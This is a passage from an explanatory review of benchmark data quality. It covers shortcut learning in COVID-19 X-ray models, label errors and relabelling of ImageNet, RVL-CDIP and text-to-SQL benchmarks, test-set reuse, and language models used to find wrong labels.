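They confirmed some of these shortcuts by editing X-rays. They swapped the letters between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the patient without the disease, but fell only from nearly 100% to 98.7% for the patient with it. In another image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in the COVID-19 images, and the estimate rose from about 0.001% to 0.8%. Both changes had a much larger effect than moving random patches of the same size, but these are single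 examples and don't show how much each shortcut contributes to the overall score.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to alter X-rays so they looked like those from the other group. It changed the lungs as a radiologist would expect, which shows that the data contained real signs of COVID-19. But it also added or removed letters and changed the edges of the image.

External validation can miss shortcuts that work in both the original and the external data. For example, if more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, a model that recognises a patient's sex will do better than guessing on both. The researchers showed that networks could recognise sex and the angle of the X-ray at new hospitals, and concluded that less than half of their models' performance came from the disease. The models lost about half their performance in the external test, which supports much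 of that conclusion, but the researchers did not measure how much of the rest came from sex or angle.

DeGrave said in a 2021 Allen School article that doctors probably used such models rarely or never, since they usually relied on laboratory tests. Several hospitals had installed at least one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Better data and tests at other hospitals

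The most direct remedy is to collect scans with and without the disease from every hospital in a study, as DeGrave and Janizek recommend in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Recognising the hospital then helps a model much less in predicting the diagnosis, although Zech's results show that the rates of disease also have to be similar across hospitals. DeGrave and Janizek also want clinicians to help identify possible shortcuts before the data is collected.

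Who assembles the data seems to matter. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that are each designed to detect one shortcut. These models detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

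With better data, models can score about as well on outside datasets, but their scores are lower than those reported in 2020. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the hospital system that supplied the training data, and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets. At a fixed cut-off, the model caught only 45% to 52% of the COVID-19 cases. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), by Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, reports that a model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution.

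For other lung diseases, *CheXternal* (2021) is a counterexample to Zech's findings. Eight models trained on X-rays from Stanford matched or outperformed radiologists on 420 X-rays from another institution. The paper suggests that larger and better datasets explain the different result. It compares the models with radiologists on the same images, which is fairer than comparing raw scores from two hospitals, because one hospital's X-rays may be harder to read.

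More recent work still finds large drops on outside data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests several network designs on four large public collections of chest X-rays, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is again perfect. The best network trained on PadChest, the Valencia collection, scored 0.82 on new images from PadChest. On two American collections, the scores of all the PadChest-trained networks fell by more than 0.5. Some of the drop may come from differences in how common the diseases are, which affects precision, but the paper found that external performance was worse in general.

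It is less clear whether researchers now do external tests more often. A review cited by Kapoor and colleagues found that they seldom did so before the pandemic, even for models they recommended for clinical practice. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, a review from November 2026, covers 27 internal validation sets and 16 external ones. That is a higher proportion of external tests than in the COVID-19 papers, but the review counts datasets rather than papers and concerns a different disease. AUCs on the internal sets rose slightly between 2019 and 2026, while those on the external sets fell.

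Reporting also remains uneven. In *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis*, an October 2026 review, only eight of 58 studies reported directly comparable AUCs. Even those eight mixed internal and external tests, so the reviewers declined to name a best method.

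## ImageNet: wrong labels and a test set reused for years

Most researchers in general image recognition have reported scores on the same 50,000 photographs since 2012, whereas researchers who worked on COVID-19 scans often put together their own test data in a hurry. A wrong label among the photographs can distort every comparison that uses them, and researchers have had years to adapt their models to these pictures.

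ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people who say they trained a model "on ImageNet" usually mean a smaller benchmark taken from the collection for a 2012 contest. The benchmark has 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and laptops, with about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. The labels of the official test set are not public, so nearly everyone tests on the validation images.

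### How the pictures got their labels

ImageNet's creators searched websites such as Flickr for the name of a class, then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, which of the pictures showed that class. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), workers saw a set of candidate pictures with a definition of the class and a link to Wikipedia. Several people voted on each picture, and classes that were hard to recognise got more votes, so a picture of a Burmese cat might need five votes while one of an ordinary cat needed fewer.

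Each label is therefore a search term that enough workers accepted for the image. Nobody asked them what else was in the picture or whether another of the 1,000 classes would fit better. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) describe the resulting errors in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. A picture of a desk with a computer, a keyboard and a lamp has one label, although several would be right. Workers accepted "passenger car" for a school bus because they never saw "school bus" as an option. Some classes are practically the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so the choice between them is arbitrary.

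### Label errors in ten test sets

Because checking every label in a large dataset by hand is expensive, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, first used models to pick out suspicious labels. For each example, a model that had not trained on it estimated the probability of every class. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how often examples of one class carry the label of another, since a tiger, for example, is more likely to be mislabelled as a cheetah than as a CD player. They added up these errors to get an expected total for the dataset and flagged that many examples, starting with those where the model's probability for another label most exceeded its probability for the given one.

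Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of the flagged examples in the two largest datasets. They chose between the original label, the model's suggestion, both and neither. The researchers counted an error unless at least three of the five chose the original label.

| Dataset | Contents | Flagged examples that workers judged wrong | Estimated errors in the whole dataset |
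|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photos, 10 classes | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photos, 100 classes | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photos of objects | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photos, 1,000 classes | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts, by topic | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews, good or bad | 55% | 2.90% |
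| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews, by star rating | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 90% | 1.35% |

The average label error rate is 3.3%. About half of the examples that models flagged turned out to have acceptable labels, so counting every flagged example as an error would have roughly doubled the total.

Not all of these "errors" are wrong labels. For IMDB, workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 errors, which suggests that many of those reviews were hard to classify. For 597 of ImageNet's 2,916 errors, most workers said that both the original label and the model's suggestion applied. Workers clearly rejected the original label for 1,721 ImageNet images, or 3.4% of all the images.

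But the method misses errors that the model didn't flag. To estimate how many, experts reviewed one flagged and one unflagged image from nearly every ImageNet class, spending 67 seconds per image compared with the workers' five. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of ImageNet's images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues put the true error rate closer to 20%. More than half of the errors in the unflagged images were again in pictures that showed both things. If only labels that don't fit the picture at all count as wrong, the experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9%.

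### When corrections change the ranking

Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 published ImageNet models on the original labels and again after correcting or removing the wrong ones. The models ranked essentially the same both times, as did 13 models on CIFAR-10. Later papers, including one by Guo described below, cite the study as evidence that label errors can change rankings, but it shows this only for test sets with more errors than the real ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets.

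The workers agreed on a different label for 1,428 ImageNet images. On these images, NASNet fell from first place with the original labels to 29th with the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that large models learn the dataset's systematic mistakes, so they are better at predicting the wrong label.

They then removed correctly labelled images at random to simulate a test set with more errors. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when mislabelled images made up 9% of the test set, which required discarding about 70% of the correctly labelled images. In ImageNet as it stands, the figure is 2.9%, counting only the errors that the method found.

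How the images were chosen may also explain part of the reversal. A ResNet-50 had flagged them, and each "corrected" label was its prediction, which the workers had accepted. This favors networks that resemble it, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second. For CIFAR-10, a VGG network flagged the images, and the small VGG-11 overtook the larger VGG-19. A fairer test needs labels that don't depend on one model.

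### Two relabellings of the same 50,000 images

Several teams have relabelled parts of the ImageNet validation set. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) lists one effort that covered 40% of it and another, *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), that covered 20%. The second asked people to choose all the labels that fitted a picture instead of confirming a single one. Beyer and colleagues did the same for the whole set in 2020 and called the result ReaL, for "reassessed labels".

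"Are we done with ImageNet?" (Beyer et al., 2020) used six models to suggest new labels for the ImageNet validation set. If all six agreed with an image's original label, the researchers kept it, which left 24,889 images for people to check. Five raters saw each of these images with up to eight candidate labels and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to each label. The researchers combined the answers with a method that gives less weight to unreliable raters. For animals, which are hard for non-experts to tell apart, they counted the original label as a sixth vote. The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and no label for the other 3,163.

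A model's ReaL accuracy is the share of images for which its answer is one of the accepted labels. Among the weaker half of the 30 or so models tested, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 extra points of ReaL accuracy, compared with 0.51 among the stronger half. Recent progress on ImageNet therefore looks smaller when measured with better labels.

Beyer and colleagues think the strongest models have partly learned which of several correct labels ImageNet usually uses. Most pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time, but the best models matched it 71% of the time. Some of that difference may be harmless, since the desktop computer could also be the most prominent thing in the picture.

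The second complete relabelling, ReImageNet, appeared in August 2026 in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). The team trained seven annotators instead of hiring crowd workers. Each annotator took a group of related classes, looked through the pictures, and rewrote the names and definitions that did not fit them. The annotators then drew a box around every object that a person would notice within five seconds. They could see model suggestions and look things up. In one case, they traced a photo labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder", a similar-looking American snake.

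They count about 12% of the original labels as wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that contain nothing from the 1,000 classes. They admit that their annotators were not wildlife experts and that the models' suggestions may have influenced them. They are still checking the labels but expect only minor changes.

### Why the relabellings disagree

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) counted an original label as wrong if neither it nor an equivalent class was among the new labels. By this rule, 15.7% of the original labels are wrong according to ReaL and 11.1% according to ReImageNet. The 11.1% is lower than Volkov's 12%, probably because Guo left out the 2% of images that ReImageNet's annotators were unsure about. For the 48,912 images that remain, the two relabellings compare as follows.

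| | Right according to ReImageNet | Wrong according to ReImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Right according to ReaL | 39,054 | 2,402 |
| Wrong according to ReaL | 4,448 | 3,008 |

The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is correct for 86% of the images. Because both accept most labels, they would agree on 77% even if each rejected labels independently of the other. Of the 9,858 labels that at least one relabelling rejects, both reject only 31%.

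Guo attributes ReaL's higher count mainly to the roughly 6% of images for which its raters accepted none of the suggested labels. ReaL's raters were supposed to answer "yes" only if they were 95% sure, so some of these labels may be right but hard to confirm. ReaL also depended on the models to suggest the right label, whereas ReImageNet's annotators could box whatever they noticed. The 2,402 labels that only ReImageNet rejects may include many animals, for which ReaL counted the original label as a vote. ReImageNet's revised definitions probably account for others.

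Neither relabelling is therefore definitive, and the percentage of wrong labels depends on what "wrong" means when a picture shows several things. Suppose a picture labelled "pier" shows a pier, a speedboat and a beach. Guo counts the label as right because there is a pier. Northcutt and colleagues would have counted it as an error if the model had suggested "speedboat" and most workers had seen both. According to ReImageNet, a further 30% of images have a correct label that is only one of several. So the share of images with a faulty label is 11% if "faulty" means that the object is absent, and about 41% if it also covers labels that are not the only right answer.

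The share of ImageNet images counted as having several objects depends on the labeling instructions. It is 14.9% in ReaL and 33.3% in ReImageNet. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but stopped because the labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked.

Correcting the labels raises some models' measured accuracy more than others'. With ReImageNet's corrected labels, EVA-02, the best of the ten models tested, rose from 91.33% to 91.38%, while GPT-5.4, a general language model that also accepts images, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02 and another ImageNet-trained model stayed first and second, but EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth.

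An earlier relabelling by the same group gives better evidence for Northcutt's suspicion that strong models learn the dataset's mistakes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 625 of the classes and compared 13 models. EVA-02 ranked first overall but 12th on single-object images whose original label was wrong, where four language models ranked highest. These images were not selected using a ResNet-50, but the annotators saw suggestions from another model, so this comparison is not entirely neutral either.

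### The images that every model misses

Guo used the relabellings to examine the images that models get wrong. All 66 classifiers that Guo tested, each trained on ImageNet labels, misclassified the same 1,892 of the 50,000 images (3.8%). ReImageNet has a definite verdict on 1,833 of these, and 61% have a wrong label. According to ReaL, the figure is 69%.

Based on the 48,912 images with a verdict, only 11.1% of all the images have wrong labels, so the filter picks out images that are more likely to be mislabeled.

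| Original label | All images | Missed by all 66 models | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 5,410 | about 1,120 | 21% |
| Right | 43,502 | about 715 | 1.6% |
| Total | 48,912 | 1,833 | 3.7% |

About a fifth of the mislabelled images remain after the filter, compared with fewer than one in 60 of the correctly labelled ones. So the correctly labelled images end up outnumbered, even though they were eight times as common as the mislabelled ones before filtering.

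A model that recognises the object is still marked wrong when the label is wrong. For 71% of the surviving images, at least one of the 66 models named something that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the picture. Only 11% of the surviving images are correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model recognised, which is what a researcher looking for hard images would want.

The effect grows gradually as the filter gets stricter. If the filter is a single ResNet-50, about a quarter of the images remain, and 28% of those have a wrong label. Each time the number of remaining images halves, the share with wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4. Guo fitted this relationship to the 66 classifiers, and it predicted the share of wrong labels for 36 other models to within 2.4 percentage points on average. It was less accurate on a newer set of test images, described below, where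 it predicted that 46% of the images missed by all 66 models would have wrong labels, but the measured share was 67%.

### Benchmarks built from hard cases

This matters because researchers often make new benchmarks this way. When models score too well on the old benchmark, researchers keep the examples that current models fail and call them hard.

ImageNet-Hard is one such benchmark. Its developers kept pictures that CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, misclassified in all 324 zoomed-in crops. They removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still wrong. About half of the benchmark's 10,980 images come from the ImageNet validation set, so Guo could look them up in ReImageNet. For 32% of the 5,464 images that had a verdict, none of the benchmark's accepted answers was correct.

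The effect on scores was smaller than that suggests. Guo rescored 103 models, accepting as correct only objects that ReImageNet's annotators had found and leaving out pictures with no ImageNet object. The best model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gained credit for right answers but also lost credit for matching wrong labels. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

When Guo instead accepted the new labels as well as the old ones, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. That scoring is too generous, since a model can still get points for naming something that isn't in the picture. But about half of the best model's original mistakes were on pictures for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer, so those mistakes are weak evidence of what the model can't recognise.

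Filters don't always have this effect on a finished benchmark. ImageNet-A also contains pictures that models got wrong, but people then kept only those that clearly showed a single object. One annotator, who saw no model answers, judged 10% of a sample to be mislabelled, no more than in ImageNet. The estimate is rough because the annotator could not decide on 60 of the 200 pictures. ImageNet-A's filter also let the models choose among only 200 classes. In Guo's re-creation, this restriction left fewer images but did not raise the share of wrong labels.

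Some of the hard images are correctly labelled. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirm as correctly labelled pictures of one object. The 36 other models scored 22% on the 5,735 images, 44% on the 444 and 79% on the whole validation set. Guo recommends that developers test their filters on a relabelled dataset and report how many wrong labels get through, but has not yet released the code for doing so.

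### Ten years on the same test images

The other worry about ImageNet is that researchers keep reusing its 50,000 validation images. They build on whatever scored best on those images, and often tune their own models on them too. This is data snooping by a whole field, and it could raise scores year after year without making the models any better at recognising objects.

The obvious test is to collect new pictures in the same way. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this first for CIFAR-10 (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018) and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points for a broad range of neural networks. They then did it for ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019), using pictures uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. They gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same task as for the original dataset and chose ten pictures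 per class, 10,000 in all, for the new test set, ImageNet-V2.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The table shows five of the models, which span several years of research.

| Model | Accuracy on the original images | Accuracy on the new images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
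| NASNet-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |

Recht and colleagues concluded that tuning on the test images did not cause this drop, though some people cite it as proof of snooping. If tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had benefited from the most of it. Instead, they lost slightly less than older models. Across all the models, each extra point of accuracy on the original images came with 1.1 points on the new ones, and their ranking hardly changed. The researchers also programmed a method from before neural networks took over the field, and it too lost 11 points.

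Chance is not a plausible explanation either. If a thousand models were each right 80% of the time, the luckiest would score only about 0.6 points too high on 50,000 images, even if their errors were unrelated. Repeatedly tuning models on the results could inflate scores by more, but it would take a lot of tuning to reach 11 points.

Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reusing the test set did so little harm. Researchers may build only on clear improvements, which works much like an algorithm that Blum and Hardt designed to protect machine-learning contests. The models people train may also be too similar for anyone to find one that happens to suit the test images. The data don't support one explanation over the other.

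### Where the missing points went

Recht and colleagues blame the new pictures, which they think are slightly harder. Their main evidence comes from three test sets they built from the same pool of Flickr images. As far as they could tell, the labels in all three were correct, but the sets differed in how many workers had agreed that a picture showed its class.

| How they chose the pictures | Average share of workers who accepted a picture | Change in accuracy from the original images |
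|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers accepted the picture | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most accepted pictures per class | 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of data cleaning changed accuracy by 14 points, about the full range among the neural networks that followed AlexNet. But the test set with the large drop was the one meant to match the original, and it did match by the researchers' own measurements.

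Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained why the match was poor. Recht and colleagues had about ten workers judge each picture, so the share who accepted it was only a rough estimate of the share of all people who would. In an invented example, 90% of people would accept a clear picture and 50% would accept an unclear one. Four in five of ImageNet's pictures are clear, but only one in five of the raw Flickr results. If seven out of ten workers accepted a Flickr picture, it is probably an unclear one that got more votes than expected, and on average about 54% of people would accept such pictures. For ImageNet pictures with the same seven votes, the average is about 76%.

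Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each picture. The workers accepted the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, whereas in the first study the new images had a slightly higher acceptance rate. After correcting for this difference, the researchers attributed 8.1 points of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy to the faulty matching. The remaining 3.6 points (±1.5) could come from other differences between the pictures or from reuse of the test set.

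Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount. In that case the ranking would hold and newer models would not lose more than older ones. If Engstrom's correction is right, the remaining drop limits this inflation to at most a few points.

*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) still calls the drop unexplained. Wrong labels are probably not the cause. By Guo's count, that paper's relabelling of the new test set found 11.9% of the labels wrong, compared with 15.7% for the original images in ReaL, which used a similar method.

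Recht and colleagues found that progress on ImageNet carried over fully to new pictures labelled in the old way. Beyer and colleagues kept the pictures but changed the labels, and found that progress carried over less and less. A model that has learned ImageNet's labelling habits would benefit on both the original test set and Recht's, but would lose that benefit with Beyer's labels. Together the two studies suggest that models have adapted very little to the 50,000 particular pictures, but have adapted to the way people labelled them. A model could learn those habits from the training images, which ImageNet's creators labelled in the same way, without anybody tuning it on the test set.

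## Scanned documents and database queries: label errors that change the ranking

Strong models seem to have learned some of ImageNet's labelling mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) measured the same effect on the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents.

RVL-CDIP has 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and resume. Its creators drew the pages in 2015 from about seven million documents that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. They did not publish definitions of the categories, and nobody recorded who assigned the labels. Nobody removed personal data either, so nearly 16,000 pages contain details such as birth dates, home addresses and Social Security numbers. Even so, 23 of 34 papers that report results on RVL-CDIP tested document classification on no other dataset. The best reported accuracy is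 98.8%.

### Checking 400,000 pages by hand

Larson and Leach first had to write their own definitions. Seven students then checked every page, which took about two years. The project lead reviewed every label that a student had rejected or doubted, but only a sample of the accepted ones, so the final count of label errors is more likely too low than too high.

They found label errors on 10.5% of the pages. Of all pages, 5.2% fit none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belong in a different category, and 1.5% fit their assigned category and at least one other. The error rate ranges from 1.5% for resumes to 31% for letters, many of which are really memos. Other people might draw the line between letters and memos differently, but the overall rate would still be 9.7% if all 3,253 letters that the team relabelled as memos counted as correct.

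The test set has 40,000 pages, of which 4,317 (10.8%) have a label error. A model with 98.8% accuracy differs from the original labels on only 480 pages. Even if all 480 were among the pages with errors, the model would have repeated the original label on the other 3,837, or 9.6% of the test set. On 640 of the pages with errors, the original label is one of several right answers. Even without those pages, the model repeated a wrong label on at least 3,197 pages.

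Many of those pages fit none of the available categories. But 1,166 test pages belonged in a different category from the one on their label, so a model that always chose the correct category would be marked wrong on them and could score at most 97.1%. A score of 98.8% is above that limit.

### How a model learns the mistakes

Models can learn these errors because the errors follow the same patterns in the training and test sets. For example, some pages contain only a notice that the image is not available online, and most of these are labeled "advertisement." Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set, including 11 with a different label.

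The parties to the lawsuits stamped index codes on about 92% of the pages, and models can also use these codes to predict a page's category. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category, perhaps because somebody filed them together. A classifier given only information about the codes, such as their position and digits, was right on 69% of the test pages, compared with about 6% for guessing.

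This spurious correlation matters most on pages whose content doesn't support their label. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, the accuracy of image models fell by 12 to 18 points on pages that fitted no category, fitted several or remained in doubt, but by only 2 to 4 points on the other pages.

In addition, 35.2% of the test pages have a copy or near-copy in the training set. Some are second scans of the same page, and others are the same form filled in with different details. The detection method misses about one pair in six, so the true share is higher. As in the leakage experiments described earlier, the copies raise scores, here by 0.9 to 3.1 points once the labels are correct. Models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP scored about the same with and without the copied pages, so the remaining pages are not harder.

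The table shows the accuracy of six models as Larson and Leach removed the defects.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected test labels | Corrected training labels too | Codes and duplicates also removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | 95.2% | 94.9% | – | – |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 94.6% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| LayoutLM | 93.4% | 94.1% | 96.7% | 95.2% |
| Support vector machine, text and image features | 93.1% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
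| ResNet-50 | 90.9% | 91.7% | 94.3% | 92.1% |
| Support vector machine, text only | 88.9% | 91.2% | 93.4% | 90.3% |

Correcting the test labels lowered the scores of the two leading models and raised those of all the others. The support vector machine with text and image features moved from fifth to second of the 15 models trained on RVL-CDIP, and the gap between it and Donut shrank from 2.1 points to 0.1. LayoutLMv3 predicted the old label on 76% of the 1,166 relabelled pages and the corrected label on 16%.

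The rest of the ranking changed little, but the differences between leading models are too small to mean much. Successive versions of LayoutLM are 0.2 to 0.8 points apart. Changing only the text-recognition (OCR) software changed a model's accuracy by 4 to 8 points, and the published papers use several different OCR programs.

Label errors do more harm when a model is tested on documents from outside its dataset. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 pages from other sources, most of them newer than anything in RVL-CDIP. Training on corrected labels instead of the original ones raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy on these pages from 83.7% to 97.2%. On RVL-CDIP's own test set, the corrections raised its score by 2.7 points.

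### Turning questions into database queries

Many organisations keep their records in databases that people search with queries in a language called SQL. A text-to-SQL system, usually built on a language model, translates an ordinary question into such a query. To test one, researchers run its query and check whether it returns the same result as the label, an official query written by a person.

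In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two of these benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, for four kinds of error. Some examples had more than one kind.

| Kind of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev (263 of 498 examples wrong) | Spider 2.0-Snow (76 of 121 wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't do what the question asks | For a question about the weather near a given point, the query swaps latitude and longitude | 77 | 37 |
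| The query misreads the database | To find the share of certain game cards that exist in French, the query counts each card once per language and returns 13% instead of 48% | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator got a fact wrong | The notes equate "grades 1 through 12" with "K-12", which includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | The question asks for the "doctor's diagnosis", which could come from either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

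In the first of the audit's three stages, an agent built on OpenAI's o3 language model examined every example. It could query the database itself, and it wrote a report on whether the question was clear and the official query correct. For the question about game cards, it counted 31,053 cards of the relevant type, found that 14,892 had a French version, and concluded that the official answer of 13% was wrong.

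In the second stage, two team members independently checked every example the agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreement. They confirmed 228 of 274 flagged examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 70 of 79 in Spider. In the third stage, they looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added errors reported by the company Arcwise. This brought the total error rates to 52.8% for BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% for Spider.

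The method could make these rates too low or too high. The experts did not systematically check the examples that the agent had passed, so they may have missed errors. But they saw the agent's argument against each flagged example while judging it, which may have made them stricter.

Other teams found fewer errors in BIRD. Arcwise's list covers 32% of the same 498 examples. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day correction of the full development set, from which the 498 come. The team changed 412 of the 1,534 examples (27%), with a cross-check and a final inspection. Jin and Zhu corrected 48 of 100 random examples from the same set. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten points, so chance does not explain the gap between 27% and 48%. The teams probably differed in how strictly they read the questions.

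If ambiguity didn't count as an error, the error rate would be between 37% and 52% for BIRD Mini-Dev and between 48% and 63% for Spider, depending on how many ambiguous examples also had another error. Jin and Zhu have a reason to count ambiguous questions, since a system that picks the other reasonable reading gets no credit. But it helps to report them separately from wrong queries, because the fix is to reword the question rather than replace the query. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), a study of fact-checking benchmarks, separates the two by correcting the wrong labels and moving the ambiguous examples to their own dataset.

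Rewording questions is also easy to get wrong. Spider's developers revised 71 of the 121 questions in 2025, but the error rate fell only from 66.1% to 62.8%, and the revisions introduced new errors in six examples.

### Sixteen systems re-scored

Jin and Zhu then ran 16 systems from BIRD's public ranking on their 100 random examples, before and after correcting the 48 faulty ones. Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. Their ranks changed by five places on average and by up to nine. The last column of the table shows the results when people corrected only the official queries, not the questions.

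| System | Original score (place) | Everything corrected | Only the queries corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1) | 71% (7) | 69% (13) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2) | 69% (11) | 71% (7) |
| GSR | 66% (4) | 68% (13) | 75% (3) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6) | 81% (1) | 75% (3) |
| CHESS | 62% (7) | 81% (1) | 80% (1) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14) | 75% (5) | 70% (10) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15) | 52% (16) | 58% (15) |

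CHESS gained the most because many of its answers that had been marked wrong were right. In five cases, for example, the annotator had forgotten to tell the database to count each item only once. SFT CodeS-15B had made the same mistake in two of these cases, so it lost credit for them.

The rank correlation between the systems' original and corrected scores was 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between their original scores on the 100 examples and on the full development set was 0.85, so the sample represented the old ranking well.

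With 100 examples, each question counts for one percentage point. The eight systems in seventh to fourteenth place originally scored between 58% and 62%, so a handful of corrections could reorder them. The 0.32 correlation is also imprecise. With 16 systems, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so the old ranking may have been nearly useless or a fair guide.

The ranking also depends on what is corrected. GSR fell from fourth to thirteenth when Jin and Zhu corrected everything, but rose to third when they corrected only the queries. CHESS came first in all four corrected versions they tried, so its rise is much better established than most of the other changes.

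Volkov and colleagues, who relabelled ImageNet, warn that label errors make rankings unstable. On ImageNet-Hard, however, no model in the top ten moved by more than two places, even though Guo estimates that 36% to 44% of the benchmark's labels are wrong. This is partly because the test was large enough for Guo to compare models on thousands of images.

Whether corrections change the ranking also depends on how evenly they affect the competitors. On ImageNet-Hard, gains and losses nearly cancelled out for the best model. Among the SQL systems, the net effect ranged from a 19-point gain to a 4-point loss. Some of these systems had probably learned the annotators' habits, as the document models had. The four systems with a specially trained query-writing model gained 2 points on average, while the other 12 gained 10. Four systems are too few to settle this, and two of them use much smaller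 models than the rest.

### Language models as label checkers

Larson and Leach also tried to find the errors in RVL-CDIP automatically, with the method Northcutt and colleagues had used on ImageNet, but it found only 11% to 23% of the wrong labels. The method relies on a model trained on the same labels, so when a mistake is common and consistent, the model learns it and the method doesn't flag it.

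A general language model doesn't have this problem unless it has seen the benchmark. Jin and Zhu's agent found 138 of Arcwise's 161 errors for 44 cents per example, and 83% of the BIRD examples it flagged were wrong. It could check suspected errors against the database, which may be why it raised few false alarms.

Checkers did less well on benchmarks for Lean, a language in which computers can verify mathematical proofs. These benchmarks pair a problem in words with a formal version. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reported that language models found most of the faulty pairs but also flagged many sound ones. The models were better at spotting explicit discrepancies than at judging whether the formal version kept the original meaning, so people still had to review the results.

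*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses language models to decide which examples people should check first. FOLIO and MALLS test how well models translate English sentences into formal logic, and about 42% of the examples the team reviewed had errors. Leading models scored 11 to 23 points higher on the corrected versions.

Another way to find label errors uses only the answers that many models have already given. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used a method from exam design that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the behaviour of each question. If strong models repeatedly disagree with a question's official answer, that answer may be wrong. Of the questions that Land flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the others. One leading model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land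 suggests that the model had trained on the benchmark or been tuned too closely to it.

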